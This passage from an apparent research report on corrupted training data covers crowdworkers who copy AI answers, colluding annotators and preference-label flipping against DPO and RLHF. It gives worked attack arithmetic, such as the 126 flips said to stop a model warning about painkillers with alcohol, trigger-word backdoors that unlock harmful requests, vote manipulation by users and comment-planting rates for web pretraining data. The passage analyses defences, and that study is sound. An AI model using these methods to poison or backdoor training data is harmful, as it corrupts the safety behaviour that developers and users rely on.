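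The crudest kinds of sabotage therefore do little harm. *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* says this of malicious workers who answer at random or always contradict everyone else. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) had twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With five votes per item, majority voting recovered 87.3 percent of the labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4 percent. With three votes per item, replacing the two adversaries with mediocre annotators raised the accuracy of majority voting from 81.2 to 85.4 percent, but raised the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method only from 88.2 to 88.7 percent.

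*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) goes further and randomises all the labels of up to half the annotators of an image dataset. Dawid and Skene's method generally did better than the paper's own models when few annotators were random, and worse when many were. In both tests, the adversaries err independently of one another, as Dawid and Skene's method assumes.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, describe a simpler crowd, which they call spammer–hammer. Each worker is a "hammer" with probability q and always right, or a "spammer" who answers at random. To reduce the error to ε, the client has to buy a number of answers per item proportional to (1/q) ln(1/ε), and their algorithm achieves this. Majority voting needs more because it gives spammers' answers the same weight as hammers'. A vote's chance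 of being right exceeds its chance of being wrong by only q, so the usual bound on the number of answers needed for a majority vote grows with 1/q². If one worker in ten is a hammer, this factor is 100 for majority voting, compared with 10 for their algorithm.

Karger and colleagues also require the average worker to be right more than half the time. If everyone lied on every question, their answers would agree perfectly, and no one could tell from the data that they were all reversed.

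### Five votes on one comment

Both models assume that, given the true label and each worker's reliability, workers make mistakes independently. Suppose abusive and non-abusive were equally likely beforehand, and three workers who are each right 80 percent of the time all call a comment abusive. The odds that they are right are 64 to 1 (0.512 against 0.008) if they worked independently, but only 4 to 1 if two of them copied the third.

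Suppose five such workers label each comment and the forum takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the probability that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1 percent. Including the cases where four or five are wrong, the majority answer is wrong with probability 5.8 percent.

Suppose instead that three of the five workers paste in answers from the same AI, which is also wrong on 20 percent of comments. Their identical votes always form the majority, so the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the client who paid for five opinions gets only the AI's.

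Colluders can do more damage with fewer people. If two of the five agree to vote wrong on a comment, the majority is wrong unless the other three all answer correctly. The probability of that is 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, so the majority is wrong 48.8 percent of the time. If the pair does this on 1 percent of the comments and answers as well as anyone else on the rest, the average error rises only from 5.8 to 6.2 percent. Their own reliability drops from 80 to 79.2 percent, which is too little to make them stand out.

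| The crowd | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 15 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone independent | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Two in five copy one AI | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| Three in five copy one AI | 20% | 20% |
| Two in five collude, on comments they choose | 48.8% | 56.4% |

Hiring more workers helps only in the first row. On a comment that the AI gets wrong, the expected share of wrong votes is c + 0.2(1 − c), where c is the share of workers who copy. When c is above 37.5 percent, the expected share of wrong votes is above one half, and a large enough crowd will almost always repeat the AI's mistakes.

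Honest workers' mistakes also violate the independence assumption, because some comments are harder than others. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) explains that Dawid and Skene's original model lets workers differ in reliability but treats all items as equally difficult. Suppose a tenth of the comments are sarcastic, and each worker reads only 35 percent of those correctly but 85 percent of the others. Each worker is still right on 80 percent of comments overall, but a majority vote of five is now wrong on about 10 percent. A larger crowd would do no better, since most workers misread the sarcastic comments.

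### How many workers use an AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) reports an experiment in which 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarised abstracts of medical papers. The researchers trained a classifier on human summaries written before ChatGPT and on summaries by ChatGPT. It attributed 33 to 46 percent of the 46 new summaries to an AI, depending on how strict a threshold they set. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals run from 20 to 61 percent. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human, which slightly supports its accuracy.

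In a larger experiment that July, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) estimated AI use on Prolific at about 28 percent when nobody discouraged it. It fell to about 16 percent when the researchers asked workers not to use an AI and showed them the text as an image. These figures are now out of date, since AI systems read images easily and far more people use them.

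More recent evidence is broader but less exact. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, including 60 percent of those with over five years' experience. The researchers who had noticed none may have had honest workers, or may not have looked. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

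Cox's article, from September 2026, is about contractors who work on OpenAI's models. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, whose work includes rating ChatGPT's answers. Their employers forbid them to use AI and have dismissed several people for it. One contractor told Cox that "tons" had been caught, and another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox spoke to, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

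An internal document instructs reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work rather than rely on detection software. Dismissals cover only the people who got caught, so we can't use them to work out what share of the labels came from an AI. The 2023 estimates don't measure that share either, because they concern summaries, which, unlike labels, have a style that a classifier can learn.

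### Why copied answers are the hard case

A worker who pastes an AI's answers usually wants to finish sooner, and may believe the answers are better. But the AI tends to give the same answer each time it sees the same comment, so workers who use it tend to make the same errors on the same comments.

Suppose the forum buys only one label per comment, and a random 30 percent of comments go to workers who copy an AI. The honest workers are wrong 20 percent of the time. A comment that the AI gets right then has a 14 percent chance of a wrong label, and a comment that it gets wrong has a 44 percent chance. This is Massart noise with a bound of 0.44. If the copiers' share rises to 40 percent, the 44 percent becomes 52 percent, so the Massart model no longer applies and the forum has to use the agnostic model. The threshold is again a copiers' share of 37.5 percent, and it depends on the honest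 workers' accuracy, not the AI's. The 2023 estimates for Mechanical Turk fall on both sides of this threshold.

Dawid and Skene's method can make copying more harmful. Suppose the same five workers label every comment, two of them copy an AI's answers, and the two classes are equally common. In the first round, the copiers match the majority on 89 percent of comments, because they need only one more vote to form one. The honest workers match it on 79 percent. When votes are weighted by these figures, the two copiers narrowly outvote the three honest workers even when all three disagree with them. This moves the estimated labels closer to the AI's answers, which raises the copiers' estimated reliability further in the next round. The method's final estimates are that the copiers are perfect and the honest workers are 68 percent reliable, and 20 percent of its labels are wrong, compared with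 10.4 percent for a plain majority vote.

Having the workers use different AIs helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

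Copying can also improve the data. If the AI in the five-worker example errs on only 5 percent of comments, three copiers reduce the majority's error from 5.8 to 5 percent. This could happen in practice. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers did text-coding tasks and agreed with human coders less than AI models did. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of the essential keywords (40 percent against 31 percent) but were much more alike. Whether a client should mind copying depends on what the labels are for. A client who wants to know which answer people prefer loses that information, even if the AI's choices are sensible. If contractors ask ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT's answers, their ratings are unlikely to correct mistakes that it cannot recognise.

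*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect workers who copy an AI, using only the labels. It builds on peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers match their peers' when nobody knows the truth. Copiers normally score very well because they match one another. The client therefore also labels the comments with a popular AI, and compares workers only on comments to which the AI gave the same label. A worker's score is how often they agree with a peer on the same comment, minus how often their answer on one comment matches the peer's answer on a different one.

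Suppose a tenth of the comments that the AI calls acceptable are really abusive. A worker who copies the AI calls all of these comments acceptable, so their answers match a peer's as often on different comments as on the same one, and they score zero. Two honest workers who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of comments. Their answers to two different comments match about 61.5 percent of the time, so each scores the difference, about 6.5 points.

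The method works against people who copy some answers from the AI and answer the rest honestly, as long as human answers remain more strongly correlated than the AI's after this adjustment. This condition held in tests on two sets of subjective labels, where the workers and the client used the same AI model. Someone who forms an opinion and then blends in the AI's answer is harder to catch, and the client may have to check many answers against the truth.

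### Groups that collude

Many clients test their workers with gold questions, to which they already know the answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that a group of workers can defeat this check. A client has a limited number of gold questions, so workers who pool what they see can infer which questions are probably gold, even when the client randomises the questions or generates them automatically. In the experiment, the workers spent more time on the suspected gold questions without neglecting the others, so the quality of the work went up. A group with worse intentions could answer only the suspected gold questions carefully.

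*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adapts the idea to preference annotation by selecting pairs where the right choice is highly certain. An annotator who copies a good AI would probably pass such a test, since the AI is likely to get the obvious cases right.

Clients can also limit a group's power by assigning the comments at random. Suppose colluders make up a tenth of the workers. If they can choose their tasks, they can put two votes out of five on any comment they want. Under random assignment, each vote on a targeted comment is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 percent, and the majority is wrong 13.8 percent of the time instead of 48.8. The group is then close to the adversary in Sloan's model, who can flip only labels selected by chance. Without random assignment, the group resembles the moderator who mislabeled the Welsh comments,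 and only the agnostic model covers it. Karger and colleagues note that workers on Mechanical Turk typically choose their own tasks and that anyone can start again with a new account. A few people with many accounts could become a majority.

A theorem in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) covers even that case. The client wants to pick out the best items, so each worker rates a random selection on a scale from 0 to 1, and the client rates a few as well. At least a share α of the workers is reliable, which in the basic version means that they make independent errors and agree with the client on average. The client has to supply a value for α but doesn't know which workers are reliable. The rest may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave.

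If fewer than half the workers are reliable, the client needs its own ratings. Without them, the colluders could agree with one another in exactly the same pattern as the honest workers, but with the items shuffled so that bad ones are rated as good. The data would then fit two rankings equally well.

A few trusted ratings are enough for the client to choose between competing blocs of workers. The reliable workers roughly agree, so they form a bloc that makes up a share α of the crowd, and the crowd can contain at most 1/α separate blocs of that size. If a fifth of the workers are reliable, the client has at most five blocs to test, however many items there are. In the simplest case, where the client never errs, a bloc that is wrong about a fifth of the items has about a 0.1 percent chance of passing 30 random checks.

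Finding the blocs is harder, because two workers who each rate a few random items out of 100,000 will almost never rate the same one. The algorithm therefore estimates which items each worker would put at the top, including those they never rated. It looks for estimates that fit the known ratings but contain few distinct patterns across workers, since reliable workers should all have nearly the same list. It also gives every list the same length, so a spammer can't gain influence by rating half the items highly. Finally, it compares the lists with the client's ratings and averages the ones that fit best.

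Let α be the share of workers who are reliable, β the share of items the client wants to keep, and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality. Ignoring constants, the client has to rate ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items. If there are as many workers as items, each worker has to rate 1/(βα³ε⁴). Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. To keep half the items with a loss of at most 0.2, the client has to rate about 150 items if half the workers are reliable, and about 200 if only a fifth are. Each worker has to rate 10,000 items in the first case and about 156,000 in the second, which is far less practical. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bound on the workers' ratings is probably not the best possible.

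The theorem also applies to copied answers, because it holds regardless of why the other workers are unreliable. People who paste in the same AI's answers form a bloc, and the client's ratings show whether the bloc's choices are better or worse than those of the people who did the work. But the theorem guarantees only the average quality of the selected items. Colluders who misrepresent only 1 percent of those items stay well within a loss of 0.2, and a small random check will probably miss them. To catch them, the client would need trusted ratings of the items the colluders care about, and so would have to guess the colluders' goal.

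## Preference annotators who choose the worse answer on purpose

A contractor who has rated answers for various AI companies told Cox in September 2026 that they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the models' training, and sometimes chose at random. The contractor added, "I'm not sure how much of a difference it actually makes", since hundreds of other people rate answers too.

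Annotators who choose at random produce random classification noise, as crowdworkers do when they guess. An annotator who always picks the worse answer means to do harm, but the effect depends on which pairs that annotator gets. Suppose a company has 300 equally busy annotators and hands out pairs at random. If one annotator reverses every choice, a third of a percent of the labels will be wrong, spread evenly over all subjects. This is also random noise, and the contractor is right to doubt that it matters much. It would matter more if saboteurs reversed only the pairs on one subject, or if the company sent that subject to a few specialists and most of them were saboteurs. Those cases fit the agnostic model rather than the random noise model.

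### From choices to a trained model

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label marking the answer the annotator preferred. Most of the theory assumes that people choose according to the 1952 Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward, a number for how good people find it, and an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This probability is 50 percent if the rewards are equal, 73 percent if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95 percent if it is higher by 3. Honest annotators therefore choose the worse answer fairly often, and those choices are part of the clean data. A label is corrupt only if it differs from the one an honest annotator would have given.

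Random flips make the rewards look more alike than they are. If 20 percent of labels flip, the 73 percent becomes 64 percent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.57 instead of 1. The 95 percent becomes 77 percent, which corresponds to a difference of 1.2 instead of 3. The better answer still wins most of the time, so the ranking of the two answers doesn't change.

Developers use the labels in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a network that scores answers so that the scores reproduce the annotators' choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For each pair,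 it minimises the loss

L = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the model gives the preferred and rejected answers, π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities for them, and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The bracket is then log 4, and σ(log 4) is 0.8, so the model in effect predicts that annotators will choose the preferred answer 80 percent of the time. The loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If the label were reversed, the loss would be −log 0.2, or 1.61.

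### A correction for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change this loss so that random flips cancel out on average. If each label flips with probability η, the corrected loss for a pair is

[(1 − η) × L(label as recorded) − η × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2η).

With η at 20 percent, the pair in the example has a corrected loss of −0.24 if its label is right and 2.07 if its label has flipped. Labels are right 80 percent of the time and flipped 20 percent of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.22, which equals the loss on the clean label.

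Chowdhury and colleagues also prove a guarantee for log-linear models, which score each answer by adding up weighted features and turn the scores into probabilities. Training only the last layer of a language model, with the rest frozen, produces such a model. The trained model's error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2η), where d is the number of weights, n the number of pairs and η the flip rate. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², as in the earlier bound for random classification noise. The correction requires the flip rate, which developers can estimate by testing several values on held-out pairs. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's public preference data, the correction did better than plain DPO and the other corrections tested.

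Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, of which 250 are about mixing a certain painkiller with alcohol. In each of the 250, one answer warns against it and the other doesn't, and honest annotators always prefer the warning. If a vote for the warning counts as +1 and a vote against it as −1, the tally is +250. If 2 percent of all labels flip at random, about 5 of these flip, and the tally falls to about 240. For pairs this similar, the correction amounts to dividing the tally by 1 − 2η, which is 0.96 when η is 0.02, and this restores it to about 250.

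Saboteurs could instead flip 200 of the 250 pairs and leave the other 9,750 alone. The flip rate is still 2 percent, but now only 50 votes favour the warning and 200 oppose it, so the tally is −150. The correction divides this by 0.96, giving about −156, so the corrected model learns to leave out the warning slightly more strongly than an uncorrected one.

As with the Welsh comments, the correction fails because it relies on an average flip rate. The true rate on this topic is 80 percent, so 1 − 2η is −0.6, and dividing −150 by −0.6 would give the right answer, +250. But the developer would have to know that most labels on this topic were false, and could then discard them instead.

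At a higher flip rate, the correction can make the model much worse. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trained log-linear models on 160,000 pairs from Reddit after flipping 30 percent of the labels, and set the correction to use the true flip rate. They measured each model's distance from one trained on the clean labels using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to the same answers. Under random flips, the correction reduced this distance from 0.041 to 0.010. When the flips fell on the pairs with the most influence on training, the correction increased it from 0.155 to 0.304. When an attacker chose the flips to steer the model towards a particular target, the correction increased it from 0.289 to 1.079. A developer who chose the correction because it worked on random flips would have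 got a better model without it in both of the other cases.

### What one flipped label does

Training adjusts a model's weights a little for each pair, in a direction and by an amount given by the gradient. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove that in log-linear DPO, flipping a label has the same effect on the gradient whatever the model has already learned.

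Let v be the features of the warning answer minus those of the other answer. Suppose the model currently predicts that annotators will choose the warning 90 percent of the time. An honest label moves the weights towards the warning by only 0.1βv (times the size of the training step), because the model already gives that choice a high probability. A flipped label moves them away from it by 0.9βv, so the difference between the two is βv. If the model had predicted 50 percent, the two labels would have moved the weights 0.5βv in opposite directions, and the difference would again be βv. A flip therefore adds the same vector to the gradient throughout training, and anyone who knows the features can calculate it beforehand. When all the layers of a network are learning, the features change too, so the shift is no longer constant.

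The honest labels together pull the model away from any target the attacker chooses. Because each flipped label contributes a fixed shift, the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to the opposite of that pull. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, though fast approximate methods exist.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the number of flips. With features scaled to length 1 or less, each flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least as many flips as the total force divided by 2β. In the painkiller example, when the model is indifferent to the warning, each of the 250 honest labels pulls with a force of 0.5βv, or 125βv in total. Each flip contributes βv, so the attacker needs 125 flips to reach indifference. A 126th flip, bringing the total to 1.26 percent of the dataset, makes the model disfavor the warning.

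A saboteur who receives pairs at random would have to label half of the dataset to expect 125 of these pairs. A small team that labels all the painkiller questions could do the same damage with about half of its labels. Random assignment therefore helps here, as it does against colluding crowdworkers, but developers give up this protection when they need specialists to judge the answers.

### How few flips an attack needs

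In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study the fewest labels an annotator must change to produce a given reward model, if the annotator can change only labels. Their central result applies to reward models that score answers using fixed features with adjustable weights. The labels affect such a model only through one total per feature, in which each label counts in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature. Any two sets of labels with the same totals therefore produce the same reward model.

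Suppose the only feature is an answer's length, and an attacker wants the model to prefer long answers. Flipping one pair in which the answers differ by 200 words has the same effect as flipping two pairs in which they differ by 100. If the attacker's original plan also includes a flip that favours a short answer, dropping it removes the need for another flip to offset it. With 3,000 features, the attacker has to match the original plan's total for every feature at once. But a dataset of 160,000 labels still leaves a huge number of combinations with the right totals, and the attacker can search for the one with the fewest flips.

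Kusaka and colleagues tested their method on an existing attack that flips 5 percent of labels to make a model's answers longer. The method reduced the number of flips most when pairs greatly outnumbered features. On Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs, it needed 30 percent fewer flips for a model with 3,072 features and 20 percent fewer for one with 5,120. The reduction was between 8 and 13 percent on a dataset of 73,907 pairs, and there was no reduction on a dataset with fewer training pairs than features.

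The attacks that flipped fewer labels were often weaker. For the smallest model on Anthropic's data, the original attack made answers 55 percent longer, and the one with fewer flips made them only 27 percent longer. This is partly because, in the theory, the attacker can set the share of annotators who prefer each answer to any value, but a pair with a single label can only favor one answer entirely. The researchers also trained the whole language model in these tests, so its features did not stay fixed as the theory requires.

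Adding features never lowers the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip to reach a given target. This is consistent with the earlier finding that richer classes of rules make backdoors possible, because Kusaka and colleagues compare the same target under different features, and a model with few features can't represent every target. If the model has no feature that separates painkiller questions from other medical questions, flipping 200 labels on painkillers will barely affect it, because thousands of honest labels on other medicines counteract them. With such a feature, the attacker needs only 126 flips. A reward model with few features is therefore easy to change as a whole but hard to change on one topic.

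The attacker in this theory has the entire labelled dataset and can flip any label in it. A contractor sees only their own assignments, so a typical contractor would have to flip more labels than the theoretical minimum. That minimum is a better guide to what someone inside the company could do.

### Removing the pairs that could do most damage

Because a flip's effect is known in advance, a defender can calculate how much harm each label could do if it were false. Yang, Xu and Lai use this in a defence called Trim-K Robust-DPO. It scores each pair as β times the length of v, so pairs whose two answers have very different features score highly. It then removes the K highest-scoring pairs, without trying to identify which labels are false, and trains on the rest. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot change which pairs are removed, because reversing a label changes the sign of v but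 not its length.

The guarantee holds for any set of at most K flips among N pairs. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ the highest score that remains after trimming. The gradient then differs from the one on the full clean dataset by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first part is the harm from throwing away clean data, which can occur even if nobody has attacked. The second is the most harm that K flips among the remaining pairs can cause. When a few pairs have far higher scores than the others, δ is small and so is the second part.

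The bound for Trim-K is weaker than it looks. With plain DPO, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N, and S/N is also one of the terms in the Trim-K bound. For example, if all 10,000 pairs have the same score s and K is 200, the bound is 0.02s for plain DPO and about 0.06s for Trim-K. Trim-K can still do better than plain DPO in practice, because removing pairs usually adds less error than the worst case allows. Yang and colleagues give a tighter bound that uses the actual error, but a defender would need the clean labels to calculate it. They also say the bounds do not rank the methods.

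In the painkiller example, if those 250 pairs have ordinary scores, trimming removes 200 other pairs and leaves the tally at or near −150. If they have the 250 highest scores, trimming removes 200 of them. If those 200 are the flipped ones, the tally becomes +50. But if the saboteurs chose which 200 to flip without regard to the scores, about 40 of the 50 remaining labels are false and the tally is about −30, so the model still learns to leave out the warning, though less strongly.

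In the experiments on Reddit data, the results again depend on which labels are flipped. In the table, "penalty" means an added term that keeps the weights close to their starting values, and lower numbers are better.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
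| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trim-K worked extremely well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs and produced a model further from the clean one than plain DPO did. Adding the penalty helped a great deal in that test, but the penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement. The penalty also moves the model 0.069 away from the clean one when there is no attack.

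The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, and the method discards useful data if K is too high. On clean labels, trimming 30 percent of the pairs moved the model by 0.018, while reducing the weight of high-scoring pairs instead of removing them moved it by 0.007. Yang and colleagues also tried choosing K by comparing models with one trained on clean labels, which a real developer would not have. Even then, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were large enough to cover the 20 percent of labels they had flipped.

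Thirty percent is far more of the labels than a few disgruntled contractors could flip, and Yang and colleagues call it a severe stress test. They ran a targeted attack at lower rates on three smaller datasets. With 5 percent of labels flipped, plain DPO stayed at least as close to the clean model on all three as Trim-K did, whether or not Trim-K included the penalty. At 20 and 30 percent, Trim-K with the penalty was clearly better than plain DPO. A developer who expects only a few percent of hostile labels may therefore do more harm than good by adopting Trim-K.

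### Annotators who also write the prompts

Some companies ask the same person to write a prompt and to judge the model's two answers. This person controls part of the input as well as the label, so they can plant a backdoor. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who puts a secret word in prompts that ask for something harmful and then marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator wants the model to obey any harmful request that contains the word but behave safely for everyone else.

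They simulated the attack on the part of Anthropic's public data in which annotators had judged how harmless the answers were. They added the word to the prompt and swapped the labels in a random share of these roughly 42,500 conversations. Before the attack, the reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 75 percent of test pairs. With 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, or 212 conversations, this fell below half, to 44 percent, when the prompt contained the word. With 4 percent poisoned, it fell to about 30 percent. On ordinary prompts, the reward model was as accurate as before, even with a tenth of the data poisoned, so a standard test would not reveal the problem.

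The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor reliably survived all of RLHF only when about 5 percent of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, was poisoned. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose or label anything. The attack also relied on the developer using the same prompts in both stages. The attacker needed less poisoned data if the developer trained for more rounds, or if the backdoor was meant to work for only one harmful topic.

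Poisoning the conversations with the most harmful answers worked about as well on the reward model as poisoning a random selection. An oblivious adversary, who has never seen the rest of the data, is therefore nearly as dangerous here as an adaptive one. In the painkiller example, by contrast, the same number of flips would do little harm if they fell at random.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. This attack requires both inserting the secret word into the prompt and rewarding the harmful answer, so a single saboteur could no longer carry it out, although two who worked on the same prompts still could.

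Other experiments suggest that the result depends heavily on the model and the training method. *PoisonBench* (2024) compares how much poisoned preference data changes different language models. Even a very small amount could change a model's behaviour substantially. The more vulnerable models also tended to show more side effects, which would make an attack easier to notice. Of the training methods tested, IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss instead of a logarithmic one, was the most resistant to attacks that make answers worse.

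*Best-of-Venom* (2024) studies an attacker who adds preference pairs to make a model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. The researchers trained the language model in rounds, each time on the answers that the poisoned reward model scored highest. The attack had a larger effect when the reward model more strongly preferred the poisoned answers, and this link became stronger in later rounds. When that preference was below a certain strength, every attack failed. Making the model negative about a subject was generally harder than making it positive.

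### When an attack needs a large share of the data

A theoretical result seems to point the other way. According to Yang and colleagues' paper on attacks, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) proves that an attacker who adds preference pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. If a company doubles its honest data, the attacker has to double the poison. By contrast, in the backdoor theory from an earlier section, the number of planted examples an attacker needs does not depend on the size of the clean dataset.

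The two results concern different goals. In the 2025 paper, the attacker wants the model to follow a target policy, a chosen pattern of behaviour across all prompts. Honest pairs on every subject counteract this, and their combined effect grows with the dataset. A backdoor depends on a secret word that appears in no honest pairs, so nothing in the clean data directly counteracts it. An attack on a single topic falls in between, because the attacker only has to outnumber the honest pairs on that topic. As long as the dataset has 250 pairs about painkillers, the painkiller attack takes 126 flips, whether the whole dataset contains 10,000 pairs or ten million.

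Dataset size is therefore a poor measure of how well the data resists attack. The developer needs to know how many honest pairs bear on the behaviour an attacker might want to change, and for rare but important questions there may be very few.

Theorems for a harsher model show the same weakness. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) assume nasty noise at rate η, which lets the attacker replace the answers as well as the labels. They study several decision-makers who learn at once, but the error grows with η in the same way as in earlier results for a single learner. The error is roughly proportional to η if the clean data cover every feature well, but the bound is proportional to √η if the data cover only good behaviour and small departures from it.

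The first bound also divides by a measure of how well the data cover the least common feature. Suppose one feature matters only for painkiller questions, which make up 2.5 percent of the pairs. Ignoring constants, dividing 2 percent corruption by 2.5 percent gives 80 percent, which is also the share of false labels on that topic. The model could therefore be badly wrong there and still satisfy the bound. Even a learner that can handle a harsher attacker needs enough honest data on each topic.

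### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a developer who trains on these ratings uses those users as a second group of annotators. An employer can check a contractor's work and dismiss them, but a user may be anonymous. Users also choose what to ask about, so they can focus deliberately wrong ratings on one topic, which contractors can't do when their work is assigned at random.

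In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) show that a single user with no special access can change a model's behaviour for everyone by writing prompts and voting on the answers. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so some will contain what the attacker wants, and the attacker's votes reinforce those. The researchers used this method to make models accept new factual claims, write less secure code and repeat false financial news. Preference training can therefore change what a model treats as fact, although developers often think of it as a way to adjust tone and manners.

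The closest formal model is additive contamination by an oblivious adversary, since users normally cannot see one another's ratings. Unlike the adversary in the theory, users can't write the answers, so the attack works only if the model sometimes produces the one they want. Targets that the model rarely produces are therefore harder to reach.

If the attacker promotes a claim about something that nobody else asks about, such as an invented company, few or no honest votes will oppose it. The attacker's votes may be enough even if millions of other people use the chatbot. On a popular subject, honest users will vote a bad answer down if they notice that it is bad, but few people who ask for code can tell whether it is secure.

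Methods that compare crowdworkers are of little use here because they need several people to judge the same item. Most prompts come from one user, who is usually the only person to rate the answer. A developer can ask paid annotators to check a sample of the ratings, but a random sample will rarely include a subject that only the attacker has raised. Limiting the number of ratings per account caps the attacker's budget only if opening more accounts is hard.

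## Web publishers who plant a few documents

Web publishers can get corrupted text into a model's training data without the developer hearing of them, unlike crowdworkers and annotators, who corrupt data that the developer has ordered from them. They can do this because companies pretrain language models on text that crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) collect from the public web. Publishers can write whatever they like on their own pages and change it later, but they can't edit anyone else's. They rarely know whether a crawler will visit their pages or whether the developer will keep the text.

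Additive contamination with a small budget describes a web publisher who plants a few documents well. A publisher who rewrites one of their own honest pages also removes a clean example, but one page among billions seldom matters. The publisher is usually an oblivious adversary, because they can read much of the web but not the finished training set of a commercial model. A budget is a more natural measure than a rate, because writing 250 pages takes the same work whether the developer collects a million other pages or a billion.

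### How much planted text gets through

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would reach a training set. They studied comments that strangers leave on web pages, and simulated the planting to avoid harming real sites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4 percent had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and filters for language and quality then kept 5.5 percent of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13 percent chance that a page picked at random would carry a planted comment into a training set.

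To get 250 planted documents into the final dataset at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section. On pages with one, the chance of success is about 4 percent, so the attacker would have to post on only about 6,300 pages.

Publishers don't need a comment section because they have their own pages, but those pages still have to pass the filters, which kept 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary comments. If a publisher's pages passed at the same rate, someone with 20 of them could expect one or two to get through, and getting 250 through would take about 3,500. These figures are rough because the sampled pages were already in the archive, so the estimate leaves out the chance that a crawler never visits. The estimate also relies on one set of published filters, and other developers may use stricter or looser ones.

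The type of text also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Planted advertisements never reached the rewriting step, because their text is not in the part of the page that crawlers save.

### Content that changes after a check

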